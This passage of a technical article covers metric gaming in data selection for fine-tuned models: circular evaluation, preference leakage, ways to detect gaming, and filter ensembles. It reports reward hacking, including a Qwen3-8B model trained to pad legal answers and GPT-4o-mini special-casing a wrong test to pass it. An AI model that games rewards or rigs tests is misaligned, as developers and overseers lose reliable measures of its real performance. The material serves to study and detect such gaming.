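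Even simple searches find outputs with very high scores. For German–English, translations chosen from a model's candidates using the metric COMET-QE averaged 0.478 on that metric, against 0.347 for the best entry in the 2019 WMT contest. Metrics that use references often rated outputs found this way as average or worse. Another metric, Prism-src, scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. It scored a sentence about a man who "has only one powerful cat" higher (−0.4) than the human translation (−1.6), in which the man has a hangover. The German word *Kater* can mean either "cat" or "hangover".

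Deutsch and colleagues used each metric's top-scoring output as the reference for BERTScore. Across systems, the resulting scores had an average correlation with the metric's own scores of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. They conclude that these metrics roughly measure similarity to the output of one particular model. The correlations alone don't prove this, because good translations tend to resemble each other, so similarity to any decent translation would correlate with quality. An earlier study they discuss found no evidence that Prism-src ranked systems similar to its own model too highly.

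Their argument also assumes that human references are better than machine output, which is less certain now. In the 2025 WMT contest, human translations were in the top-rated group for only six of 15 language pairs, so a metric that scores a machine translation above the human one may be right. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared metrics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* and concluded that references still contribute information. But references are becoming less independent of machines. Any references that WMT (2026) supplies for its contest between metrics are machine translations that people have edited or that an automatic process has selected.

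The argument applies to the restating model. The developer computes BERTScore against the original text, which is also the model's input, so BERTScore has no independent reference here and a verbatim copy scores highest. A restatement written by a person would be an independent reference, and scoring against it would reward copying less.

### Circular evaluation

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when the same judge both improves a search system and grades it. It used 60 systems from a 2024 contest in finding passages that help answer a question. Both people and an LLM judge called Umbrela had graded how relevant each passage was. For the original systems, the rankings based on these two sets of grades agreed well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.84, which means that they disagreed about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs.

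Dietz and colleagues then reordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades and ranked the systems again.

| Systems | Kendall's τ between Umbrela and people |
|---|---|
| original | 0.84 |
| reordered by Umbrela | 0.63 |
| reordered by Umbrela, best 20 only | 0.44 |

Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades, which would leave almost no room for improvement. By human grades, they scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

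Human grades also improved, so the reordering helped. Circular evaluation can therefore exaggerate a real gain. The loss of agreement was worst among the best systems, which researchers most need to tell apart. The experiment is an extreme case because it used the same grades for reordering and evaluation. A judge that only filters training data affects the output less directly, so the inflation should normally be smaller.

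### Which checks have different errors?

The table lists possible checks for the restating model, from most to least likely to share BERTScore's errors. The order is inferred from how the checks work, not measured.

| Check | Error it may share with BERTScore | Weakness of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the original | rewards copied wording | penalises correct rewording |
| Another embedding metric | treats similar words such as weekdays as near-matches | doesn't show which detail changed |
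| Entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another | may depend on a similar language model | misses omissions unless run in both directions |
| Questions answered from the restatement | few, if the questions cover details | misses facts that no question covers |
| LLM judge from another family | some, through shared training text | favours certain styles |
| Exact outcomes, such as matching dates and figures | almost none | covers only a few kinds of fact |
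| Human raters | almost none | expensive, and inconsistent when tired or rushed |

The selection metric in this example makes word overlap the first thing to consider. In the translation experiments, chrF moved in the opposite direction from COMET, a disagreement that most neural metrics did not show. BERTScore depends heavily on shared words, so a model that has learned to copy will improve on both BERTScore and word overlap. Another embedding metric, such as SBERT, can be more useful against copying, since SBERT depended far less on word overlap than BERTScore did in Kaster and colleagues' regressions. SBERT may still not detect an output that gives the wrong day.

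An entailment model should recognise that a cancellation on Thursday doesn't follow from one on Tuesday. But a restatement that omits the captain's illness does follow from the original, so the developer also needs to check whether the original follows from the restatement.

Question answering ignores wording, so its errors are quite different. But the answering model may guess correctly without the text, as it often did for the patient's sex in Zhao and colleagues' medical test. The questions can also be biased. Deutsch and colleagues examined QuestEval, which generates questions from a document and its summary and checks the answers against the other text. It scored nearly all the summarisation systems they tested above the human-written summaries. They suspect this happened because part of the metric was trained on the same news summaries as the systems, and so relied on the same signals.

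An LLM judge can compare the two texts fact by fact, but judges tend to prefer text from their own model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest using one model family only for evaluation, or taking a majority vote among several judges, excluding any related to the system under test. They add that the bias may persist, because different families train on overlapping text.

A second metric is least likely to share the first one's errors when it checks an exact outcome. To test its search engine, the design company Canva has a language model invent documents and a search query for each, so that every query has one known right answer. Canva then confirms improvements with experiments on real users. For restatements, a program could extract every date and figure and compare them with those in the original. It would wrongly reject a restatement that replaced "Tuesday" with "the day after Monday",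 and it would miss one that changed a ferry to a train.

Human ratings are the closest of these to the target, but only if the raters work independently, without seeing the BERTScores or a judge's verdicts. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer first were much more likely to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. They recommend planting wrong labels among the machine's suggestions to see whether raters notice.

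A verbatim copy would pass most of these checks, including ratings by people who are asked only whether the facts are the same. The developer wanted the same facts in different words, and faithfulness checks don't measure whether the wording changed, however many of them agree.

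## How can one test whether a fine-tuned model has gamed its selection metric?

A model can score well on its selection metric either because it has improved at the task or because it has learned the metric's errors. To tell which, a developer can train several models that differ only in how their training data were chosen. A model may have gamed its selection metric if it does better on that metric than its other results would predict.

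### Training matched models

For the restating model, metric A could be BERTScore, and metric B could be the share of questions about the original text that a separate model answers correctly from the restatement alone. As a check outside both metric families, a program can compare the dates and figures in the restatement with those in the original, and people can rate a sample of the outputs.

1. Set aside about 1,000 texts for testing, and remove close duplicates of them from the training pool.
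2. Build three training sets with one restatement of each remaining text. The first set takes a random candidate, the second the candidate with the highest BERTScore, and the third the candidate with the most correct answers.
3. Fine-tune the same starting model on each set, with the same settings and number of steps.
4. Have each model restate every test text once, without using a metric to pick among several attempts.
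5. Score all the restatements on both metrics and the check.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Training set | BERTScore | Questions answered correctly | Dates and figures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.60 | 70% | 90% |
| chosen by BERTScore | 0.70 | 71% | 88% |
| chosen by questions | 0.63 | 80% | 94% |

Each selected model does best on its own metric, but for different reasons. The BERTScore model gamed its metric. It gained 0.10 on BERTScore, while its question score hardly changed and its dates and figures got worse. The question model gained 10 points on its own metric, and the check rose too, so at least part of that gain is real. Its BERTScore rose little, perhaps because correcting a date barely changes that score.

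A model can therefore gain more on its own metric without gaming it if the two metrics measure different real qualities. The comparison can also miss gaming if both metrics make the same mistakes, since the gain then appears on both.

### The arithmetic on published translation scores

Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese models can be compared in the same way. This table gives each model's improvement over the random-sample model. Lower MetricX scores are better, so for that metric the table gives the size of the drop.

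| Training pairs chosen by | COMETKIWI | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKIWI | 72.99 − 67.79 = 5.20 | 3.93 − 2.59 = 1.34 | 26.57 − 24.36 = 2.21 |
| MetricX | 72.08 − 67.79 = 4.29 | 3.93 − 2.44 = 1.49 | 24.04 − 24.36 = −0.32 |

The COMETKIWI model wins on COMETKIWI by 0.91 points and loses on MetricX by 0.15. These differences are in different units, so it helps to work with ratios. Write $G_{A,B}$ for the gain on metric B of the model whose data metric A chose, and compute

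$$c = \frac{G_{B,A}}{G_{A,A}} \times \frac{G_{A,B}}{G_{B,B}} = \frac{4.29}{5.20} \times \frac{1.34}{1.49} = 0.74.$$

The units cancel, and so does any overall difference in quality between the models, because a better model's gains rise on both metrics by the same factor. A value of 1 means neither model has an extra gain on its own metric. If the extra gain makes up the same share $f$ of both models' own-metric gains, then $(1-f)^2 = 0.74$ and $f$ is about 14%.

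A model can have such an advantage even when it wins on both metrics. For English–German, the COMETKIWI model won on both COMETKIWI (70.63 to 68.15) and MetricX (4.90 to 5.22). The same calculation gives $c = 0.60$ and an own-metric share of about 22%, more than for English–Chinese. The ratio doesn't make sense when a filter produces a worse model than random selection does, as the MetricX filter did for German–English.

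The character-overlap score chrF belongs to neither the COMET nor the MetricX family. For English–Chinese, it rose for the COMETKIWI model and fell slightly for the MetricX model, which is a reason to doubt the MetricX model's narrow lead on MetricX. The MetricX model also scored better on the version of MetricX that uses reference translations (2.66 against 2.86, where lower is better), but that version is too closely related to the selection metric to be an independent check.

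The remaining 86% of the gains may still partly reflect errors that both metrics share, and without human ratings, these scores can't show which model people would prefer. The scores also have no error bars, so a difference as small as 0.15 could be due to chance.

### The same comparison with LLM judges

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with language models as judges, except that the judges wrote the training data instead of filtering it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the students against one another.

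Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. Their preference leakage score for a pair of models simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with students based on Qwen-2.5-14B, the score was 37.1% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 25.4% for Llama and Gemini, and 1.0% for GPT-4o and Llama.

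The last figure has at least two explanations. GPT-4o and Llama may like the same style, so that each favours the other's student as much as its own, or only Gemini may be biased, which would raise both scores that involve Gemini and leave the third near zero. The score averages over both judges, so it can't separate these cases. It also assumes that the judges are equally good at recognising quality, so a judge that is better at spotting its own student's real strengths would raise the score even without bias.

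Li and colleagues also mixed each model's answers with data from other sources, and the bias grew with the model's share of the mixture. The developer of the restating model could similarly train on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples are chosen by BERTScore and the rest at random. An own-metric advantage that grows steadily with the BERTScore-chosen share is unlikely to be due to chance.

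### Tests on individual outputs

Average scores don't show whether every restatement moved slightly closer to the original or a third of them became copies. For each test text, the developer can subtract the random model's scores from the selected model's and plot the change in BERTScore against the change in the question score. Metric gaming shows up as texts whose BERTScore rose while their question score fell or stayed the same.

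Noise can produce the second pattern without any gaming. Suppose both scores really rise by 1 unit on average, and a noise-free check would give a line with a slope of 1 through the origin. If noise in the check flattens the slope to 0.5, the line crosses the vertical axis at 0.5, so BERTScore seems to rise even where the check doesn't. The developer therefore needs a second plot for an improvement made without using a metric, like the one Pombal and colleagues got from a larger translation model. Here, a larger restating model trained on random examples would be enough.

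Another test edits facts on purpose. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) defines a *faithful preference rate*, which is how often a model gives a faithful summary a higher score than an unfaithful one:

$$\text{FPR} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y^F,\,y^U}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{s(x_i, y^F) > s(x_i, y^U)\big\}\Big].$$

Here $x_i$ is a source text, $y^F$ a faithful summary, $y^U$ an unfaithful one and $s$ the model's score. A rate of 0.5 means no preference. For restatements, $s$ can be the average log-probability per token that the fine-tuned model gives to a sentence. The developer creates unfaithful versions by changing one number or name in correct restatements, or by adding a "not".

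A harder version of the test uses pairs like the two ferry sentences, where a near-copy gives the wrong day and a free rewording gives the right one. If the BERTScore model does as well as the random model on single edits but much worse on these pairs, it has probably learned to favor copying over accuracy.

A test for gaming should control separately for answer length and copied wording. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, BERTScore tended to fall as answers got longer relative to the reference, with a correlation of −0.37. A score based on the answers' factual claims showed no such trend. Mistral Large 3 came first on factual correctness but sixteenth on BERTScore. A model that restates answers could therefore raise its BERTScore by cutting explanations, even useful ones.

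The developer can measure copying by counting how many of a restatement's four-word sequences also appear in the original, and then compare the models only on outputs with similar lengths and copying rates. If the BERTScore gain disappears, length and copying probably produced it. The developer needs to measure copying in any case, because a verbatim copy would pass the check on dates and figures.

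Sharon and Hope (*RATIO*, 2026) used controls of this kind for a search model fine-tuned to find, for example, sentences that respond to a stated research problem. The model might have succeeded by recognising the typical style of such sentences, so they repeated the test using only candidates in that style. Fine-tuning still raised the ranking score by 14.8 to 22.1 points, depending on the task. After fine-tuning, the top results also shared fewer words with the query, which rules out word matching as the cause of the gain.

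Counting repetition takes little compute. Zhao and colleagues set a 50% limit on repeated four-token sequences, but apply it only to outputs with at least eight such sequences, counting overlapping ones. An output needs 11 tokens to contain that many, so the rule never flags a shorter headline. They separately count identical outputs for different inputs, ignoring capitals and spacing. These duplicates are more worrying than repetition within an output because they suggest that the model ignores its input. Duplicates stayed below 1% in all the versions trained with different selection scores, even where repetition within outputs rose.

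The last test is to have people read the texts on which the metrics disagree most. From 1,000 test texts, the developer might take the 100 where BERTScore rose most relative to the question score, to see how the model fails, and add 100 random ones to estimate how often it fails.

| Test | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of changes | noise in the check makes a real improvement look inflated | the check shares the metric's error |
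| Edited facts | an edit happens to replace a rare name with a common one, which the model finds more probable | the model ranks ready-made sentences correctly but still makes errors in its own writing |
| Length and copying controls | the text consists mostly of names and technical terms that have no substitutes | the model has learned another habit, such as stock phrases |
| Repeats and duplicates | the source repeats itself, as song lyrics do | the duplicates differ by one word |
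| Reading the disagreements | the most extreme cases look bad for almost any metric | both metrics overlook the same error |

### Getting usable ratings

When an LLM judge replaces human readers, the reliability of its verdicts depends heavily on the set-up. *VERITYGATE* (2026) had a judge compare 150 pairs of explanations, one grounded in a set of evidence and one not, in both orders. The judge picked whichever explanation came first in 83% of its calls and changed its verdict in 66% of the pairs when the order was swapped. When it was consistent, it clearly favoured the ungrounded explanations. It never saw the evidence, so it could assess only how useful each explanation seemed. A judge of restatements should therefore see the original, and only verdicts that stay the same in both orders should count.

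It also helps to ask about faithfulness one sentence at a time. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a summary sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every claim in it. Rewording is acceptable, and doubtful cases count as unfaithful. Human raters could follow the same rules. Omissions need a separate question, because a fact left out of the restatement has no sentence to judge.

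Sharon and Hope's human evaluation is a good template for the side-by-side version. Five graduate students compared search results from before and after fine-tuning, in shuffled order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned results 81 times and the original ones 15 times, with 35 ties. The evaluation covered 125 queries and took a little over 30 hours. However, each comparison involved 20 search results, which is far more reading than two short restatements.

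### Following the gap during training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give two formulas for detecting when a score diverges from the real goal. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped producing an answer in the required form. Its outputs grew until they hit the length limit, which may have cut off the final answer.

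Let $m$ be the reward for each output and $c$ its correctness (1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 if there is no answer). The first formula is the correlation between the two over the most recent outputs,

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\{m_{s}\}_{s=t-W}^{t},\ \{c_{s}\}_{s=t-W}^{t}\big),$$

with a window $W$ of 128. The second is the *regret gap*,

$$\big[\bar m(t) - \bar m(0)\big] - \alpha\big[\bar c(t) - \bar c(0)\big], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar m, \bar c)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar c)}.$$

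The bars mark smoothed values, and $\alpha$ converts a change in correctness into the change in reward that would normally go with it. Sahoo and Shenk estimated $\alpha$ from the first 10% of training. At the end of training, the correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097, so the reward had risen about 1.1 more than expected from the change in correctness.

The estimate of $\alpha$ is questionable because it depends on reward and correctness moving together early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, however, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose. The experiment also used only one random seed.

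Filtered fine-tuning needs a different set-up, because the model trains on a fixed file and doesn't produce a stream of scored outputs. A correlation computed along that file would describe the candidate pool, not the model. The developer should instead save checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training), have each one restate the same test texts, and compute the correlation across texts. The random-sample model at the same step replaces the starting point in the regret gap. For checkpoint $k$, the gap becomes

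$$\Delta M_k - \alpha\,\Delta T_k,$$

where $\Delta M_k$ and $\Delta T_k$ are the selected model's leads over the random model on BERTScore and on the check. To estimate $\alpha$, the developer can use models that no metric has influenced, such as models of several sizes trained on random examples.

Suppose that across those models, BERTScore normally rises by 0.005 for each percentage point of correct dates and figures, so $\alpha = 0.5$. In the invented results above, the BERTScore model has a gap of $0.10 - 0.5 \times (-0.02) = 0.11$. The question model's gap on BERTScore is $0.03 - 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.01$, which is close to zero.

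The correlation can drop even without gaming, because it becomes unstable when nearly every restatement is correct and the check hardly varies. It can also stay the same while the model games the metric. If copying adds 0.03 to the BERTScore of every output, the regret gap increases by 0.03 but the correlation doesn't change. A noisy check makes $\alpha$ too small, which can exaggerate the regret gap of a model that has really improved. A check that shares BERTScore's errors hides part of the gap.

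One check in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment was too closely related to the reward. They designed a third score to detect lawyerly style without substance, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured. This score rose to 0.98 out of 1 and no longer distinguished one output from another.

### Chance, seeds and sample sizes

A paired bootstrap shows how much a difference between models' scores depends on the choice of test texts. The developer draws 1,000 texts at random from the 1,000 test texts, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Each time a text is drawn, the developer must include every model's output for it, so that a difficult text counts the same number of times for each model.

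This interval does not account for chance variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires several runs with different random seeds and, for the control, a fresh random sample each time. Suppose each restating model's question score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a lead of 2 points would be weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.6 points.

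Human ratings require larger samples than people tend to expect. After training, Sahoo and Shenk's legal model gave only about 35 usable answers. It got 65.7% of them right, with a 95% interval from 49% to 79%, so its accuracy may have been no better than chance. Detecting a true 60–40 preference in side-by-side comparisons with 80% probability takes about 190 verdicts that aren't ties, or around 260 comparisons if a quarter of them are ties. Rare errors are much harder to compare. Telling a 5% rate of wrong details from an 8% rate takes roughly 1,050 outputs per model if the samples are independent.

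Choosing a checkpoint by the same score that is later reported biases that score upward. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias on 75 training runs. They repeatedly split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the questions used to pick it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half. Almost all of the apparent gain was luck, because the best of 10 or more noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

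Choosing checkpoints by accuracy, even on separate validation questions, gave no clear improvement over keeping the final one. The simplest rule for the restating experiment is therefore to keep every model's final checkpoint. A developer who still wants to choose should use separate texts and compare the same number of checkpoints for each model, because a model with more checkpoints has more chances to score well by luck.

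Chang and colleagues measured the effect of reusing test questions, not of reusing a metric. Choosing checkpoints by BERTScore on fresh texts would remove the bias they found, but it would be a second round of selection by the same metric, so it would still favour the checkpoint that had best learned BERTScore's errors.

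## What reduces the problem, and what can no filter remove?

A metric does the most damage when it is the only criterion for selecting training data. Developers can limit the damage by combining several metrics, adding a second requirement, filtering less strictly, or choosing examples by how much they improve a trained model. All of these methods still depend on measuring something, and a model can learn things from its training data that nobody measured.

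### Combining metrics

As with evaluation metrics, averaging several selection metrics cancels only the errors they don't share. Suppose each metric's error varies as much as quality does, and the errors of any two metrics have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $k$ metrics then has an error variance of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

times that of a single metric. The table applies this to the top-10% filter from the earlier examples.

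| Selection by | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| one metric | 1.24 |
| four metrics, error correlation 0.5 | 1.38 |
| unlimited metrics, error correlation 0.5 | 1.43 |
| four metrics, independent errors | 1.57 |
| a perfect metric | 1.75 |

Four metrics with independent errors are better than any number of metrics that share half of theirs.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used human raters to test ensembles of metrics. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 translations of each sentence, and the researchers picked one using either a single metric or an ensemble. Their main ensemble ranks the translations by each metric and picks the one with the best average rank. A translation that comes first on one metric and 90th on another therefore loses to one that comes tenth on both. Raters marked errors in the translations of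 400 sentences for each of six language pairs.

Choosing translations with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases raters found it significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored those translations significantly above the greedy ones. An ensemble that mixed neural metrics with word- and character-overlap scores significantly beat greedy decoding and was the best system in five of the six language pairs.

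The gains were uneven, as the Chinese–English results show. The figures are average error points, so lower is better. The third method used the quality estimation form of MetricX to shortlist 32 translations and the ordinary form to choose among them.

| Type of text | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX shortlist, then MetricX | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| User reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
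| Manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

Using two metrics from the same family didn't beat greedy decoding on any of these types of text, while the mixed ensemble beat it on two. Each row covers only part of the 400 sentences, so small differences mean little.

One of the Chinese sentences means that a seller hadn't shipped an item yet but could do so in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET picked a fluent translation meaning that the item was out of stock. COMET and COMETKIWI scored it below the greedy translation, and the mixed ensemble picked a clumsier but accurate translation.

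Kovacs and colleagues suggest that using a single metric helped earlier models mainly by making their translations more fluent. Newer models already write fluently, so they gain less, but the loss of accuracy remains. MBR selection may add to this loss because it favours fluent mistakes that many candidates share.

The experiment had only one rater per sentence, and it used the metric to choose finished translations, not training data. Training uses the metric less directly, and the metric's flaws may matter less there. In the 2023 Google study, training on translations chosen by MetricX alone reduced the errors that professional translators found.

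### A second condition

An ensemble lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. A second condition doesn't allow this, because an example must pass both checks. How much it helps depends on the examples that have already passed the first check. Let $p$ be the share of correct examples in the pool, and let $k_r$ and $k_w$ be the shares of right and wrong examples that pass the first check. Among these, shares $m_r$ and $m_w$ also pass the second. The odds that a kept example is correct are then

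$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{k_r}{k_w}\times\frac{m_r}{m_w}.$$

In the earlier example, a BERTScore filter kept false restatements at twice the rate of correct ones. This lowered the correct share from 90% to 82%, so the odds of correct to false fell from 9:1 to 4.5:1. A developer could then add a program that compares dates and figures with the original. If it passes 95% of the remaining correct restatements and 20% of the remaining false ones, the odds rise to about 21:1, and about 96% of the final set is correct. If the second check is instead another embedding metric that also scores "Thursday" and "Tuesday" as nearly the same, it might pass 95% of both groups. The odds would then stay at 4.5:1, and the developer would only lose 5% of the remaining data.

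The best evidence for adding a second condition to the score comes from the repeated selection experiment in translation, where BLEURT fell without checks on output language and length but rose with them. Those two checks covered exactly the errors that the selection metric had been rewarding. Zhao and colleagues' rule about names and numbers is another such condition, but they didn't report a run without it.

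A second condition also affects which kinds of text stay in the training set. If each figure in a restatement has a 98% chance of being correct, a text with one figure passes the check 98% of the time, but a text with 20 figures passes only 67% of the time. Texts with many figures would become rarer in the training set. Sampling more restatements of those texts until one passes would keep them in.

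### Milder filters

Milder selection should reduce metric gaming, since strict filtering often lowers performance, but it also loses some of the benefit of filtering. If quality and the score's error follow the same bell curve, removing the worst 20% of examples raises average quality by 0.25 standard deviations, while keeping only the best 20% raises it by 0.99. Removing the worst is better only if the metric is more accurate at the bottom of its range than at the top. This is plausible for BERTScore, which gives nonsense much lower scores but can't reliably rank good restatements. Few studies have tested this directly by comparing both methods with the same score on the same pool.

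Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare different thresholds in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* They filtered pairs of images and captions, trained a model to match the two, and averaged its accuracy over 38 tasks. One filtering method, DSIR, keeps captions whose wording resembles that of the target tasks. The other, D4, removes examples that are too similar to each other.

| Share kept | DSIR | D4 |
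|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 50% | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| 30% | 0.108 | 0.109 |

Both methods did best at their mildest setting, but neither beat training on the whole pool, which scored 0.134. A third filter, which kept the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best according to an existing model, scored 0.147. A strict filter can therefore be the best choice if its score suits the task.

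Soft best-of-n, a milder form of best-of-n selection, picks an answer at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the answer's score. When $\lambda$ is 0, the score has no effect, and when it is very large, the method always picks the top-scoring answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, with the right $\lambda$, soft best-of-n reached the same peak quality as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew, instead of declining. But finding the right $\lambda$ requires some measurement of true quality. In some of the paper's tests, the score disagreed with true quality from the start, so even light selection made the answers worse.

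### Choosing examples by their effect on training

A developer can also skip the question of what a good example looks like and measure which examples improve the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, give a formula that explains how this works. If one training step on some data has loss $\ell$ and learning rate $\eta$ (the step size), the loss on a validation task changes by about

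$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla \ell \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell.$$

The gradients $\nabla\ell$ and $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ measure how each loss changes with small changes in the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how the validation loss curves. For small steps the first term dominates, so an example is useful if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the validation loss.

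*Filter Like You Test* (2025) trains a scoring model on such gradients from the training sets of downstream tasks. It can also learn to combine the scores of other filters. On a benchmark of image–caption filtering, a model trained on the filtered data classified 40.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on labelled examples. This was 5.5 points above earlier methods that used only public resources, but its average score across 38 tasks was only 0.4 points above theirs. The method may have specialised in tasks like ImageNet, or earlier methods may have had more room for improvement there.

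Selecting data by its training effect replaces a text score with a validation task, but that task is still a proxy. If the developer picks restatements that improve accuracy on short news items, the model may get worse at contracts, and measuring the effect on news items more precisely will not reveal the decline. Ivison and colleagues saw something similar when they chose data to match a chat benchmark. The AlpacaEval score rose, but the average of their seven tests fell.

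Most such methods score each example separately, which ignores overlap between examples. One careful restatement of a ferry notice may help the model a lot, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, therefore measured the effect of whole groups. For a group $G$ added to training data $D$, they compute

$$L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid \theta_{D\cup G}) - L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid \theta_{D}),$$

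which is the change in loss on 128 reference examples when $G$ is included. They built groups whose members had nearly the same average score individually but covered between one and 20 topics. The measured effects of the groups differed far more than the individual scores suggested. The table gives the average benchmark scores of models trained on groups chosen in three ways.

| Training stage and group size | Random | Individual scores | Group scores |
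|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 5,120 | 30.86 | 31.20 | 31.99 |
| Pre-training, 10,240 | 30.82 | 30.54 | 31.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, 128 | 34.21 | 33.53 | 35.22 |
| Reinforcement learning, 512 | 33.96 | 34.16 | 35.15 |

Selecting by group scores did better in every comparison, but individual scores were at a disadvantage because Jiao and Xiong had deliberately made them nearly equal across groups. The lead in the first row comes almost entirely from one test, SQuAD's short-answer questions, where group selection scored 16.2 and individual selection 10.3. On the other seven tests, both averaged 34.2.

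A second experiment by Jiao and Xiong supports their argument better. They compared five selection methods on web text that a model had rephrased up to 50 times. Only the methods that accounted for relations between examples improved on the baseline. Scoring groups takes a lot of computation, so they suggest doing it only where the gradients within a group differ widely, since individual scores are most likely to be misleading there.

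Developers often test a filter on a small model before using it for a large one. Wang and colleagues found that the result can depend on the learning rate. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset was better at one common learning rate, but the deduplicated version was better at a slightly higher one. In their formula, the second term can outweigh the first at higher learning rates and reverse the ranking.

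To address this, they train the small model with a very low learning rate, which keeps the first term dominant. They used the small model to rank 23 ways of preparing a dataset, such as different filters and mixtures, then trained billion-parameter models on the same datasets, tuning the settings for each. Lowering the small model's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the rank correlation between the two sets of results to above 0.95. The change makes small trials much better at predicting the larger model's validation loss, but doesn't make that loss a better measure of what the developer wants.

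### AI agents that curate data

Coding agents, which write and run programs without step-by-step human help, can automate the search for a good filter. In the main experiment by Kang and colleagues, an agent chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model and returned its scores on eight benchmarks. The agent then revised its selection, making ten attempts in all.

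The untrained model averaged 28.8 on the benchmarks, and training on the full pool raised this to 37.1. Each agent's score below is the average of its best attempts from each of three sessions.

| How the 10,000 examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random, average of ten samples | 31.9 |
| At random, best of ten samples | 32.5 |
| LESS, which estimates each example's effect on the target tasks | 33.6 |
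| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, told to adapt published methods | 34.0 |

With open instructions, the agents mostly adjusted how many examples came from each source, or changed length limits and random seeds. They rarely tried a different kind of method, even when they had a list of alternatives. This changed when the instructions required every attempt to adapt a specific published method.

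Claude Code first selected the examples that the untrained model predicted worst and scored 33.7. It then excluded those with the highest loss on the answer, suspecting that many were noise, and scored 34.9, the best of these attempts. Earlier in the same session, it had selected examples by an LLM judge's ratings and scored 31.9, slightly below its random sample. In its notes, it attributed the low score to the judge's preference for wordy answers.

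The benchmarks that guided the search also provided the final scores, so these results don't show whether the gains hold on unseen tasks. An automatic check blocked training data that closely matched the test questions, but an agent could still favour the kinds of examples that suited the eight benchmarks. Luck also raises the score when only the best attempt counts. If random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as it did across the random samples, the best of ten equally good attempts will average 0.46 points above their mean. Claude Code's lead of 1.8 points over the random average is too large for luck alone to explain.

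New searches with two other models and with another data pool each beat random selection by only 0.4 points. Gains this small could be luck, unless the random scores were also the best of several runs. These searches also used the same eight benchmarks, so they test whether agents can repeat the process with other models and data, not whether a chosen dataset helps with new tasks. Kang and colleagues recommend evaluating agents' datasets on held-out tests and reviewing them before use.

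### Training on perfectly filtered answers

A filter controls only what it measures, and the model still trains on everything else in the examples it keeps. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed what can happen even when a filter makes no mistakes. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by cheating with code that treated the wrong test as a special case.

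1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any cheating that remained. An LLM judge identified the cheating, and manual checks caught two or three cases that the judge had missed.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the 146 remaining answers, without the instruction that encouraged cheating.
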